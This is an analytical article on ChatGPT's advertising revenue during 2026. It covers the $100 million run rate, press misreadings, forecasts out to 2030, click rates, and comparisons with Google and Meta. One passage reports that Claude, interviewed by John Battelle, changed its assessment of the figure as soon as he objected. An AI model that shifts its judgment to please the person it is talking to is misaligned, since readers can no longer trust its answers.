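On March 31, OpenAI (2026) wrote in a funding announcement that it was "generating $2B in revenue per month". An annual run rate of $100 million is $8.3 million a month, so ads were about 0.4% of OpenAI's revenue. In the same quarter, ads made up 98% of Meta's revenue and 70% of Alphabet's.

Leaked figures support the round figure of $2 billion. OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to documents it had shared with its shareholders. Reuters described the documents in *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (Dey, 2026) but could not immediately verify them. The revenue averages $1.9 billion a month. OpenAI had ended 2025 at about $1.78 billion a month, and steady growth from there to a quarterly total of $5.7 billion would put March at about $1.96 billion.

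That growth is about 3% a month, compared with about 11% in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* named early ad tests as one of three sources of OpenAI's growth in the quarter, along with business sales and the coding agent Codex. On these rough numbers, monthly revenue rose by about $180 million between December and March, and ads contributed $8.3 million, or roughly 5%, of that increase. Ads therefore made up a larger share of OpenAI's growth than of its total revenue, but the other two sources must have contributed far more.

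Subscriptions also brought in much more than ads. OpenAI said business customers provided more than 40% of its revenue, which leaves less than $1.2 billion a month from consumers. Ads brought in about 0.7% of that amount, roughly what one million Go subscribers pay at $8 a month. The number of paying consumers rose by about 8 million from the end of 2025 to the first quarter, according to PYMNTS. Even if those subscribers paid only half the US price of Go, they would add $32 million a month, nearly four times what ads did.

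Ads were also not yet doing much to pay for ChatGPT's free users. According to Dey, OpenAI spent $3.7 billion more than it took in during the quarter, or $41 million a day. A year of ads at the March rate would have covered less than two and a half days of that shortfall.

### Audience, number of ads and price

The same revenue can come from very different numbers of ads, depending on their price. ChatGPT reached a $100 million run rate with about 4.6 million ads a day at $60 per thousand. An app that charged $6 per thousand would have to show 46 million a day to match that. It would probably have less room to add more, because it would already be showing ten times as many.

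Advertising revenue is the number of people multiplied by the number of ads each person sees and the price of an ad. At $60 per thousand ads, the average American ChatGPT user saw about one ad every three weeks. Meta takes in $250 a year, or 68 cents a day, per North American resident. At the $10 to $15 per thousand that The Keyword gave as Meta's usual price, that is 45 to 68 ads a day for each resident. These numbers are rough because Meta publishes changes in its average price but not the price itself.

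On these figures, Meta had at most four times as many people to advertise to in North America as ChatGPT had in the United States. It charged about a fifth as much per ad but showed each person roughly a thousand times as many ads. Nearly all of the revenue gap came from the number of ads, which OpenAI deliberately kept low during the test.

However, OpenAI could not close the gap just by showing more ads. An Instagram user scrolls past dozens of places for an ad in a few minutes, while someone asking ChatGPT for help with a cover letter may read one long answer and leave. The price of ads would probably fall too. By April it had already dropped as low as $25 per thousand impressions, according to PPC Land.

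Google's and Meta's first quarters are also a fairly good guide to the rest of the year. Multiplying their ad revenue for the first quarter of 2025 by four gives $267.5 billion for Google and $165.6 billion for Meta, and the actual totals for the year were 10% and 18% higher. ChatGPT's ad pilot had no earlier year to check against, and its revenue was changing much faster. Sensor Tower estimated a sevenfold rise in ads in early March. If prices were steady during that rise, Google's ad business was more than 20,000 times as large as ChatGPT's on March 1 and about 3,100 times as large by the time OpenAI announced its figure.

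## How the press read the figure in March 2026

OpenAI had given reporters the round figure of $100 million and a few percentages but no financial accounts, so most of the coverage repeated the figure and then interpreted it. Some outlets took it as proof that advertisers wanted to be in ChatGPT. Others doubted that the ads worked, or compared the figure with Google's sales. At least one misreported the annual run rate as money OpenAI had already received.

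### Demand, and whether the ads worked

Reuters reported that OpenAI attributed the figure to robust early demand. It added that analysts thought ads could bring in significant revenue from ChatGPT's users but might annoy some of them and damage trust in the product. It also said that OpenAI had chosen David Dugan, a former Meta advertising executive, earlier that week to lead its global advertising team.

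More than 600 companies had joined a trial with a high entry price, and some had committed far more money than ChatGPT could use. They made those commitments before seeing any results, so the demand was real, but only for a chance to try the ads. Only repeat purchases would show whether advertisers liked them, and few had had time to make one by late March.

PPC Land went further and wrote that demand had outpaced "even aggressive internal projections". OpenAI had published no projections for the pilot, and a forecast reported soon afterwards makes this claim hard to believe. On April 9, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026. A pace of $100 million a year is 4% of that. OpenAI may have beaten a modest target for the first six weeks, but reaching $2.5 billion required the pace to rise many times over.

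The market research firm EMARKETER was more cautious, and saw "long-term potential rather than proven performance". Agency executives had noticed no measurable business results from the ads. One executive had told The Information that ChatGPT showed the ads too rarely for anyone to judge them. Sam Huston of the agency DEPT complained to Adweek about a lack of transparency in how OpenAI served ads. By March 21, days before OpenAI's announcement, The Information was promoting an exclusive headlined "OpenAI's First Advertisers Can't Prove ChatGPT Ads Work".

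These complaints are about missing evidence, not bad results. An advertiser who received only counts of impressions and clicks couldn't have proved that the ads worked, even if they did. According to EMARKETER, OpenAI still planned to extend the pilot past April and wanted firmer commitments from advertisers in the form of insertion orders, which are contracts that fix a campaign's dates, terms and spending. EMARKETER suggested that brands able to afford the upfront cost could test the ads as part of a wider plan.

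EMARKETER thought ChatGPT's reach might be the best reason to advertise there. It cited the measurement firm Comscore, which counted 72.9 million American visitors in January. They spent an average of 79.4 minutes each on ChatGPT that month, in visits averaging 7.9 minutes. That is about ten visits per person, or some 24 million visits a day. A $100 million run rate implies about 4.6 million ads a day at the launch price, or roughly one for every five visits. OpenAI may therefore have meant people who used ChatGPT on a given day when it said that fewer than 20% of users saw an ad daily. The percentage fits the run rate much less well if it refers to everyone who used ChatGPT in a month. The comparison is rough, since some people visit several times a day and usage may have changed by March.

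John Battelle, a co-founding editor of Wired who wrote a book about Google's rise, disputed the figure on his technology and business blog, in *First Person Singularities, Epistemic Supply Chains, and Load Bearing Euphemisms*. On April 9 he interviewed Claude, the chatbot of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and told it, "I do not buy that $100 million annualized revenue figure." He argued that a handful of pilot advertisers had each spent less than a million dollars in one month.

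Battelle's total is about right, since $100 million a year is $8.3 million a month, but his "handful" of advertisers is doubtful. If ten advertisers had accounted for the total, each would have spent an average of $830,000 in a month, more than three times the $250,000 that OpenAI typically asked larger advertisers to commit for the whole trial. OpenAI also counted more than 600 advertisers, so the average was about $14,000 a month.

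Battelle's argument gives a reason to doubt that the money would keep coming, but not that OpenAI had earned it, and he was more convincing about the future revenue. He said the people he knew who controlled big ad budgets were not yet impressed, though they were watching as closely as they had watched Google and Meta in the early years. The day after the launch, *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) had compared the simple sponsored links to the first ads on Google and Facebook, and predicted that they would grow into a far more sophisticated system over the next few years.

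Claude's answers in the interview are less useful as evidence because its assessment changed as soon as Battelle objected to the figure. It first called the early signal "real", then "a press release metric, not a business". But it suggested sensible things to check, such as how many advertisers renewed and whether the big agency groups moved a meaningful share of their clients' budgets to ChatGPT. OpenAI had not disclosed either of these.

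### Big Tech's dominance

The comparison with Google appeared within days. *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*, in the financial newsletter The Daily Upside, called the growth impressive but pointed out that Big Tech already dominates digital advertising, with Google selling more than $80 billion of ads a quarter. That figure fits the busy Christmas quarter, but Google averaged $73.7 billion a quarter in 2025 and sold $77.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The difference hardly matters here, because ChatGPT's ads were on pace for $25 million a quarter.

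The Daily Upside also argued, perhaps more damagingly, that the ads did little for OpenAI's shaky finances. OpenAI had just closed Sora, its video-generating app, which cost an estimated $15 million a day to run. A year of ads at the March pace would have paid for less than a week of Sora. If the estimate is right, closing the app saved OpenAI about 55 times as much per day as the ads brought in. The company had also been telling investors that it would spend around $600 billion on computing through 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that is $13.7 million an hour, so a year's ad revenue would pay for about seven hours.

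Futurism, a technology news site, took a more hopeful view in April. It advised readers to treat OpenAI's projections with suspicion but called $100 million "a handsome chunk of change" for a pilot that had begun in February. It saw reason for optimism in Google's hundreds of billions in ad revenue, which Google earns by using what it knows about people to show them vast numbers of ads. Futurism reasoned that people were turning from search engines to chatbots, and that advertisers might learn even more from their long conversations than from their searches.

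The Daily Upside used Google's revenue to show how far behind OpenAI was, while Futurism used it to show how much there was to win. Both readings fit the numbers. ChatGPT's ads would have needed a year to earn what Google earned in three hours, so they were no threat to Google or Meta in March 2026.

The size of Google's and Meta's lead doesn't by itself mean that a newcomer can't grow. That would follow only if companies already advertising with them won't move much of their money elsewhere. Meta's own history shows that a company can grow despite Google's lead. Google was already a giant in online advertising when Facebook was a small company, and Meta's ad revenue is now two-thirds of Google's. But Meta is a single success picked with hindsight, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's odds.

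Advertisers' habits would probably hold OpenAI back. Suppose a shoe shop spends $1 million a year on Google search ads and knows from its records that each dollar brings in $4 of sales. If it moves $50,000 to ChatGPT, it gives up about $200,000 of fairly predictable sales for a return it can't measure. Its staff would also have to learn a new system and explain the experiment to their boss, so Google can keep most of the shop's ad spending without doing anything new.

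But the shoe shop's habits also make OpenAI's job easier, because the shop already has an advertising budget and people who know how to write a short text ad. OpenAI doesn't have to persuade it that online advertising is worthwhile. OpenAI also needs only a little from each such customer. Advertisers spent $114.2 billion on American search ads in 2025, and they could supply ChatGPT's $100 million by moving about $880 of every million dollars they spend. Supplying $1 billion would take about $8,800 of every million, which the shoe shop might spend just to try ChatGPT's ads.

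The best evidence about why advertisers stayed away in early 2026 comes from Phillip Thune, chief executive of the search intelligence firm Adthena, which has about 400 clients. He told Digiday that OpenAI had asked a growing number of them for a minimum commitment of $250,000. Some agreed, but most declined. Thune expected the others to agree once OpenAI dropped the minimum. He said they could quickly work out whether the ads were worth the price, but "don't want to spend $250,000 to figure that out".

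On this account, most of them stayed out mainly because of the cost of a trial, not loyalty to Google. Thune was only predicting what his clients would do, but OpenAI soon gave them the chance. Axios reported that in early May OpenAI removed the minimum, which had already come down to $50,000, and began to sell ads by the click. By August 31, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the platform had tens of thousands of advertisers and a run rate of $1 billion. OpenAI had also expanded to more countries by then, so the lower entry price can't explain all of the growth. Still, the run rate had risen tenfold in about five months despite Google's and Meta's dominance.

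None of this shows which budgets the money came from. Advertisers could have paid for ChatGPT ads by spending less on Google or television, or by increasing their total spending. The Daily Upside wrote in September, in *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*, that ChatGPT's ads could draw directly on budgets for Google and Meta, though advertisers still considered the format untested and relatively expensive.

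Habit may also matter more as the sums grow. The shoe shop can risk $8,800 without good data, but moving $200,000 would be reckless without evidence that ChatGPT's ads sold at least as many shoes as Google's. The early growth therefore shows that OpenAI could attract trial spending in a market that others dominated, but it is much weaker evidence that advertisers would give OpenAI a large part of their regular budgets.

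### A yearly pace mistaken for six weeks' revenue

In its May article on OpenAI's self-serve tool, Axios wrote that a Reuters report had suggested OpenAI "banked over $100 million in revenue" after six weeks of the pilot. The Reuters headline and first sentence both gave the figure as annualized revenue. Axios was closer in April, when it wrote of $100 million in "annual recurring revenue", which is a yearly rate.

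The size of the error depends on how OpenAI calculated the run rate. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* (Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, The Information) multiplied the past month's revenue by 12. If OpenAI did the same, the ads earned $8.3 million in the latest month. Including the roughly twelve days before it, the six-week total would be between $8.3 million and $11.5 million, and probably near the bottom of that range because the ads started slowly. If OpenAI instead annualized its pace at the end of the six weeks, the total would be even lower.

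| Assumption about the first six weeks | Revenue received | Overstatement in "banked over $100 million" |
|---|---|---|
| Full $100 million pace from the first day | $11.5 million | 9 times |
| All revenue earned in the latest month | $8.3 million | 12 times |
| Steady rise to the full pace on the last day | $5.8 million | 17 times |
| Revenue doubled weekly to the full pace | $3.8 million | 26 times |

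The first row is the most favorable to Axios's reading and the least realistic. If ads had earned money at the March pace from the launch, they would have brought in only about $23 million even by early May, twelve weeks later.

The mistake also distorts any comparison with Google. A reader who believed that OpenAI had received $100 million in six weeks could reasonably annualize that to $869 million, a pace OpenAI didn't announce until the end of August. That is 0.28% of Google's annualized first-quarter ad revenue, about nine times the correct share of 0.032%. Google's ad revenue was still more than 350 times the mistaken figure.

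The Campaign Asia headline "OpenAI’s ChatGPT Ads trial surpasses $100 million in six weeks" could lead readers to think that ChatGPT had earned $100 million from ads in six weeks. The article's first sentence includes the word "annualised", but many people read only headlines. Futurism's phrase "chunk of change" also makes the $100 million sound like money already received. The confusion is understandable because the original announcement referred to both six weeks and a year in one sentence.

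## April to July 2026: OpenAI's $100 billion target and the outside forecasts

On April 9, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced the $100 million run rate, Axios reported that the company had been telling investors to expect advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, a thousand times the March run rate. The projections assume that OpenAI's products will have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, about three times as many as ChatGPT had in early 2026.

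Axios relied on a single unnamed source, but The Information obtained almost identical forecasts, of $2.4 billion for 2026 and $102 billion for 2030. OpenAI therefore probably showed investors numbers like these. Martin Peers of The Information doubted that anyone could take revenue forecasts that far ahead seriously. He recalled that the analyst Jim Chanos, a well-known skeptic, had said in February that OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses".

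### What the target requires

| Year | Projected ad revenue | Multiple of the year before | Added in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | – | – |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 | $8.5 billion |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 | $14 billion |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 | $28 billion |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 | $47 billion |

To reach $100 billion in 2030, revenue has to multiply by an average of 2.5 each year for the four years after 2026. The percentage growth rate falls over that period, but the amount of revenue added each year does not. The $47 billion that OpenAI expects to add in 2030 equals the amount EMARKETER expected Meta to add in 2026, an unusually strong year for Meta.

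These are totals for calendar years, not run rates. The pilot had probably earned about $8 million by the end of March, so OpenAI needed to average $277 million a month for the rest of 2026 to book $2.5 billion. That equals $3.3 billion a year, a pace OpenAI had not reached by early December.

The 2030 target is 34% of Google's 2025 advertising revenue and 51% of Meta's. EMARKETER's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year* (2026) put OpenAI "on par" with competitors like Google by 2030, but Google's ad revenue would have to fall by two-thirds for that to be true. Amazon, the third-largest seller of digital ads, is a closer match, since EMARKETER expects it to earn $97 billion from them in 2027. The Information reported that OpenAI projected total revenue of $284 billion in 2030, so ads would supply about 36% of it, compared with 0.4% in March 2026.

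The $100 billion target works out to about $36 for each of 2.75 billion weekly users. Meta's revenue per user in 2025 was $57.03, according to Mobile Dev Memo's *How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?*. Comparing the two figures may make the target look too modest, because Meta's is per daily user and a weekly count includes people who use ChatGPT only once that week. Mobile Dev Memo instead used $60 per user, which would produce $100 billion from 1.67 billion people. If 60% of ChatGPT's weekly users opened it on a typical day, OpenAI would have to earn roughly as much from each daily user as Meta does.

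About 15% of ChatGPT's users were in the United States, by Mobile Dev Memo's estimate, and 15% of 2.75 billion users would be more people than the country has. Most of the new users must therefore come from places where advertisers pay less. Nate Elliott, an EMARKETER analyst quoted by PPC Land (2026), wrote that OpenAI expected about half of the $100 billion to come from the United States. That is roughly $147 per resident. Meta was already earning about $250 per resident of the United States and Canada in early 2026, but it showed many more ads than ChatGPT has room for.

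To earn $36 a year from each weekly user, OpenAI would have to show each of them 1.7 ads a day at the pilot's launch price of $60 per thousand impressions, or four a day at $25. *What ChatGPT Ads Could Mean for Google Search Budgets* (Cripps, 2026) put ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 2.8 per weekly user. At $25, OpenAI would therefore have to show more ads than users now send messages, and those messages include requests for help with code or translation. That could be possible if people use ChatGPT far more by 2030 or if answers carry several ads each. Otherwise OpenAI would have to raise the price, which advertisers will accept only if the ads sell more.

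### The outside forecasts

EMARKETER published the lowest forecast on June 4. *US AI Advertising Forecast 2026* (Elliott, 2026) separates standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT from Google's AI search products. The firm expected the standalone chatbots together to earn less than $1 billion from ads in 2026 and $5.41 billion in 2030.

Both figures cover only the United States, but EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s ad inventory expands, attracts big brands despite basic ad tools* sets them beside OpenAI's worldwide target without mentioning the difference. The $100 billion target is more than 18 times the $5.41 billion figure. The $50 billion that Elliott said OpenAI expected from the United States is about nine times that figure, which fits Goodwin's statement in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads could miss $100 billion revenue target* that OpenAI was on course to miss by 90%. Even this smaller gap assumes that ChatGPT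 takes every dollar spent on chatbot ads.

Wall Street analysts were more optimistic. Those at the bank Truist expected about $30 billion in 2030, according to Cripps, who doesn't explain their method. In January, before the pilot began, Mark Mahaney of the investment firm Evercore ISI thought $25 billion or more by 2030 was reasonable, as Windows Central reported. In July, New Street Research ended a series of OpenAI ad scenarios with a figure above $100 billion, which MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) called "remarkably bullish".

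PPC Land (2026) reported that an April 14 note from the bank Barclays projected OpenAI's advertising revenue at $2.4 billion for 2026 and $102 billion for 2030. The Information attributed the same numbers to OpenAI itself. Barclays more likely adopted the company's projections than reached them independently, so its note adds little evidence that they are right.

| Forecast by | Published in 2026 | Coverage | 2026 | 2030 |
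|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April (reported) | Its own ads, worldwide | $2.5 billion | $100 billion |
| Barclays | April | ChatGPT | $2.4 billion | $102 billion |
| New Street Research | July | OpenAI | – | Above $100 billion |
| Truist | By May | OpenAI | – | About $30 billion |
| Evercore ISI | January | OpenAI | Several billion | $25 billion or more |
| EMARKETER | June | All standalone chatbots, US only | Under $1 billion | $5.41 billion |

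If the United States accounted for half of the world's chatbot advertising, EMARKETER's forecast would correspond to about $11 billion worldwide. Truist's figure for OpenAI alone is nearly three times that, so the forecasts' different scopes explain only part of the gap.

### Why the forecasts differ

Price accounts for much of the rest of the gap. EMARKETER expects the cost of a thousand ChatGPT impressions to fall to about $15 by 2030, PPC Land reported, while the Barclays model assumes that prices recover quickly. At $15, chatbots would have to show Americans about a billion ads a day to earn $5.41 billion a year. At the launch price of $60, the same number of ads would earn about $21.6 billion, and chatbots would need to show 2.3 times as many to reach OpenAI's $50 billion.

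EMARKETER doubts they can show that many ads. According to Elliott's analysis, chatbots would have to put ads into nearly every commercial answer to reach even the firm's own forecast. He also expects most people to encounter AI on Google. EMARKETER's *The AI advertising race isn't playing out as expected for marketers* counts ordinary search ads that appear next to Google's AI summaries as AI advertising, and these make up 82.5% of the US total in 2026. The firm expects AI advertising to grow from $32 billion to $68 billion by 2030, when those search ads would still make up 58% and chatbots 8%. Most of the rest would go to ads inside conversational search products such as Google's AI Mode.

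If EMARKETER is right, Google will keep most of the money even as people switch to AI. In a note to its forecast, EMARKETER (2026) also models a scenario with more chatbot advertising. In that scenario, advertisers shift spending from AI Mode and the ads beside AI summaries to formats such as the ads the firm expects in Google's Gemini in 2027. Much of that money would only move between Google products.

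Elliott argued that the most optimistic forecasts need AI to replace search entirely and AI ads to be the most effective ever created. OpenAI's target doesn't require AI to replace search entirely. Its $50 billion from the United States would equal 44% of what advertisers spent on American search ads in 2025, and some of it could come from other budgets or from growth. The second condition is closer to what the target requires, because ChatGPT has so few places for ads that each one must bring in a lot of revenue.

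The forecasts also depend on users putting up with the ads. In an Ipsos survey that EMARKETER cited in April, 63% of consumers agreed that ads reduce their trust in AI answers. Yet 83% of online adults told Forrester they would keep using free AI services that carried ads, and only 6% said they would pay to avoid them. People often tolerate ads they dislike, but neither survey measured how they would react to several ads a day.

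### Meta overtakes Google, by one measure

EMARKETER forecast that Meta would pass Google in advertising revenue in 2026. It expected Meta's ad revenue to grow 24.1% to $243.5 billion and Google's to grow 11.9% to $239.5 billion. It expected Meta to lead in the United States as well. Its analysts credited Meta's automated ad-buying tools, AI-generated ads and short videos on Instagram and Facebook.

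The result depends on using net figures. Quartz (2026) reported that EMARKETER subtracts content acquisition fees as well as traffic costs. If Google's gross ad revenue also grew by 11.9%, it would reach about $330 billion, still about 35% more than Meta's.

First-quarter results, published after the forecast, made it look plausible. Google took in $62.1 billion from advertising after traffic costs, and Meta took in $55.0 billion. EMARKETER's other deductions from Google's revenue came to roughly $5 billion a quarter in 2025. Subtracting the same amount from the first-quarter figure would leave Google less than $2 billion ahead of Meta, which was growing twice as fast.

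OpenAI's ad revenue is too small to have much effect on the contest between Google and Meta. EMARKETER expected Google's net ad revenue to rise by $25.5 billion in 2026. Even if OpenAI met its $2.5 billion target and took all of that revenue from Google, the loss would equal only about a tenth of Google's expected gain. Meta's expected gain of $47.3 billion was about 19 times OpenAI's target.

### Cheaper ads, sold by the click

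The price of ChatGPT ads fell from $60 to as low as $25 per thousand impressions in nine weeks, according to PPC Land. The lower figure was probably not yet typical in mid-April, since the trade publication AdExchanger had reported days earlier that the price was still $60. In May, Cripps put the general price at roughly $25.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, took the drop in CPM as a sign that OpenAI was barely in the advertising business. PPC Land thought it amounted to an admission that ads sold only by the impression weren't worth $60. Cripps offered a less gloomy explanation, linking the drop to the growing supply of ads. All three could be partly right, because high prices for something new and scarce rarely last once it becomes easy to buy.

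The supply of ads grew, with people using the mobile app seeing about twice as many per hour in July as in April, according to Sensor Tower estimates cited by EMARKETER. Sensor Tower also counted more than 820 advertisers in July, up from about 300. It must have missed many, since OpenAI had reported more than 600 advertisers in March and thousands by June, so the growth in Sensor Tower's count is more informative than the count itself. The largest advertisers included Booking Holdings, Expedia and Home Depot.

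On May 5, OpenAI began opening its self-serve tool, Ads Manager, to American businesses. A business can register, enter its payment details, set a budget and a bid, upload an ad and follow the results without speaking to a salesperson. Axios pointed out that this matters most to small companies that can't afford to hire a big agency.

OpenAI also let advertisers pay by the click, and it had recently added tools that report purchases and sign-ups after a click. Suppose a language school bids $4 a click and ChatGPT shows its ad 1,000 times. The school pays at most $28 if seven people click and nothing if nobody does. OpenAI now bears the risk that people ignore the ad, whereas in February the school would have paid $60 for the same 1,000 impressions regardless of clicks. The school can also compare the cost of a new student from ChatGPT with the cost from Google, which the pilot's first advertisers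 could hardly do.

These changes made it easier to take money from Google, at least in small amounts. Cripps reported bids of $3 to $5 a click, comparable to Google search. But advertisers can also easily see when ChatGPT does worse. In MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing*, an advertiser named Jaffray said he had spent $415 on three campaigns and got nearly 9,000 impressions, 60 clicks at about $7 each, and no interested buyers. A test that small can't show much about the ads in general, but it is the kind a small business would run before deciding whether to spend more.

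### Click rates

The 0.91% click rate for ChatGPT ads, often compared with 6.4% for Google search, comes from one Adthena client, according to Campaign Asia's *‘Still finding its feet’*. The 6.4% is a benchmark for search ads in the same sector. Adthena's *ChatGPT Ads* page later presented the 0.91% simply as the click rate of ChatGPT ads.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb Data* (2026), which used broader data, reported an even lower overall click-through rate of 0.68%, with 1.57% for the best brands. The overall rate was about twice the 0.35% that Similarweb gave for display ads, the banners on ordinary websites. People still clicked on ChatGPT ads much less often than on search ads, perhaps because the ad appears below an answer that may already have settled the question.

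A low click rate matters little to an advertiser that pays by the click, as long as the people who do click buy something. Criteo, which sells ChatGPT ads, studied 500 American retailers in February and found that visitors from ChatGPT bought at 1.5 times the rate of other visitors, according to Cripps. The ad pilot had only just begun, so most of those visitors must have followed ordinary links in ChatGPT's answers, and people who click on ads may behave differently.

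ChatGPT's low click rate is mainly a problem for OpenAI. At $4 a click and a rate of 0.68%, a thousand impressions earn $27, close to the reported price of $25. At Google's rate of 6.4%, they would earn $256, and OpenAI could reach $50 billion a year in the United States with about half a billion ads a day instead of the roughly five billion it would need at 0.68%. Unless ChatGPT's click rate or the value of a click rises sharply, Google can expect to keep most search spending.

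### Whether people search Google less

ChatGPT could also reduce Google's advertising revenue without selling any ads, if people asked it things they would otherwise have searched for. In July, PPC Land (2026) reported on *Answering Without Referring* (Shi, Zhu and Gu, 2026), which found that access to ChatGPT's web search feature had cut conventional searches by 9.4%. The paper used desktop browsing records of American households from October 2024 to July 2025.

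OpenAI opened the search feature first to paying subscribers, then to free users with accounts, and finally to people without accounts. The July version of the study followed 3,882 households that gained access at one of these stages and compared them with households that used neither ChatGPT nor its rival Claude. Households with access made 3.14 fewer searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo, where they had averaged 33.5 before. After twenty weeks, the decline had reached 17%. However, chatbot users may change their habits for reasons that don't affect people who avoid chatbots. When the study compared two groups of ChatGPT users instead, the average decline was only 4.9%.

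A revision in November dropped the 9.4% figure and used a better comparison. It followed 945 households that had used ChatGPT without an account and gained the search feature on February 5, 2025. The comparison group was 429 households that used Google's Gemini and had never used ChatGPT. Over the next 25 weeks, ChatGPT use rose but the estimated change in conventional searches was zero. The margin of error was about plus or minus 3.7 searches a week, so the study can't rule out a fall as large as the one reported in July.

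The revision did find that searches fell by about 36%, or 3.7 a week, among households that had searched less than the median to begin with. But these households added only about one ChatGPT session every nine weeks, so each extra session would have had to replace some 34 searches to explain the fall. Their existing ChatGPT use may also have begun to replace searches, but the mismatch is a reason to treat the result with caution.

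Shi and colleagues also tracked households that took up ChatGPT during the period. These households' searches rose at first, but were down by about 39% after 20 to 30 weeks. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the fall, because people choose when to start using it and may do so when their needs are changing. An earlier study, *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, also found fewer Google searches from around 20 weeks after adoption, using data from 2022 and 2023.

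Google can lose searches without losing revenue, since many searches show no ads. UCLA Anderson Review described research in which people saw about as many search ads after they started using chatbots, because they still used Google to find particular websites. Losing product searches would reduce revenue more. The November revision found 27% fewer visits from search engines to consumer brands' websites, but this estimate was statistically weak and was smaller under another method.

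Any lost searches had not yet slowed Google's search revenue, as its first-quarter growth showed. Elliott noted that more people were using Google, that they were spending more time there, and that regular AI users were more likely than average to search several times a day. Heavy internet users probably use both AI and search more, so this doesn't rule out AI replacing some searches. There was even less sign of harm to Meta. Shi and colleagues detected no change in visits from search engines to social media, and most people don't open Instagram to look something up.

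## August to October 2026: $1 billion a year, beside Google and Facebook when young

On August 31, 2026, OpenAI announced that ads in ChatGPT had reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after their launch. It reported tens of thousands of advertisers, ads in more than 40 countries and over a billion weekly users. The run rate had been $100 million on March 26, so it grew tenfold in about five months, an average of 56% a month, or a doubling every seven weeks.

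A run rate of $1 billion is about $83 million a month, but OpenAI did not publish a monthly figure to support it, as Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*. According to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*, the $1 billion excludes free credits, which work like gift cards and which OpenAI had given to many advertisers.

Ads had brought in about $175 million since February if the run rate grew by a constant percentage from March to August, or about $245 million if it grew in a straight line. Nate Elliott of EMARKETER, quoted in MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*, called the announcement "both incredibly impressive and terribly disappointing", because the run rate left OpenAI almost no chance of reaching its $2.5 billion target for 2026.

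ChatGPT's new run rate of $1 billion a year was 0.32% of Google's annualized first-quarter advertising revenue and 0.45% of Meta's. In that quarter, Google earned $1 billion from advertising about every 28 hours and Meta about every 40.

### Where the growth came from

OpenAI did not break down the increase, but a few figures limit how much each cause can explain.

| | Late March | End of August | Change |
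|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate | $100 million | $1 billion | 10 times |
| Countries with ads | 1 | More than 40 | – |
| Advertisers | More than 600 | At least 20,000 | Roughly 30 times or more |
| Average yearly spending per advertiser | $167,000 | At most $50,000 | Down about 70% or more |
| Price per thousand impressions | About $60 | About $25 | Down 58% |
| Impressions per day | 4.6 million | 110 million | 24 times |

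The last two rows are rough, because the $25 price dates from the spring and may have changed by August.

Lower prices alone would have cut revenue by more than half, so ChatGPT had to show about 24 times as many ads to earn ten times as much.

American users alone could have accounted for most of those ads. Sensor Tower estimated that 5% of mobile users saw ads in mid-March, and OpenAI called 85% eligible. Reaching all of the eligible users would multiply the audience by 17. Sensor Tower also saw ads per hour double between April and July. Multiplying the two increases gives 34, which is too high because they overlap. The average number of ads per hour also rises when more people start to see ads.

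Four of the seven advertising executives who spoke to Digiday in June said that ChatGPT was showing more ads and that they were spending more as a result. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* began with three days of data in July and reported a significant rise in the share of answers with ads once it had about two weeks of data. More ads could also use up some of the money left unspent in March.

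Expansion abroad probably contributed less than the jump from one country to 40 suggests. David Dugan, who runs OpenAI's advertising sales, wrote that ads were live only in the United States when he started in early April. (Gosby (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads hits US$1 billion run rate in under 200 days*, dates the Australian and New Zealand launch to March, when OpenAI announced it.) The pilot had only recently added 31 European markets, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. Businesses in Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa could not use the self-serve tool until the day of the $1 billion announcement, so their purchases through it can't have contributed to that figure.

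Google's early years also suggest that foreign users bring in less revenue than American ones. In 2003 more than half of Google's traffic came from outside the United States, but only 29% of its revenue did. OpenAI said that advertisers outside the United States accounted for a growing share of its revenue, but didn't give a figure. Rijo counted 63 countries on OpenAI's list by September 24, so much of the foreign growth may have come later.

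The new advertisers mattered more. If the 600 or so advertisers from March had kept spending at their old average, they would have supplied $100 million of the $1 billion. Newcomers would have supplied the other $900 million, at no more than about $46,000 each. Some of the early advertisers surely spent more once there were more ads to buy, so the newcomers' share was probably smaller than 90%. OpenAI said small and medium-sized businesses had become "a material share" of its ad business, and that most campaigns now used bids for clicks or for results such as sales.

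The causes also depended on one another. So many small advertisers could not have joined without the self-serve tool, and OpenAI might not have found buyers for 24 times as many ads without those advertisers.

The number of ChatGPT advertisers rose from 60,000 on October 7 to 100,000 two weeks later, according to MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026). In September, a deal between OpenAI and Amazon let Amazon's advertisers buy ads in ChatGPT, as Hale (2026) reported in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*.

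### Complaints from advertisers

Days before the announcement, MediaPost collected complaints from small agencies. One came from Peter Jaffray, the Canadian agency head whose $415 test had produced no buyers. His click rate was 0.6%, compared with the 2% he usually got from search ads. He ran the campaign in June, before OpenAI let advertisers target ads by location, so he was testing an older version of the product.

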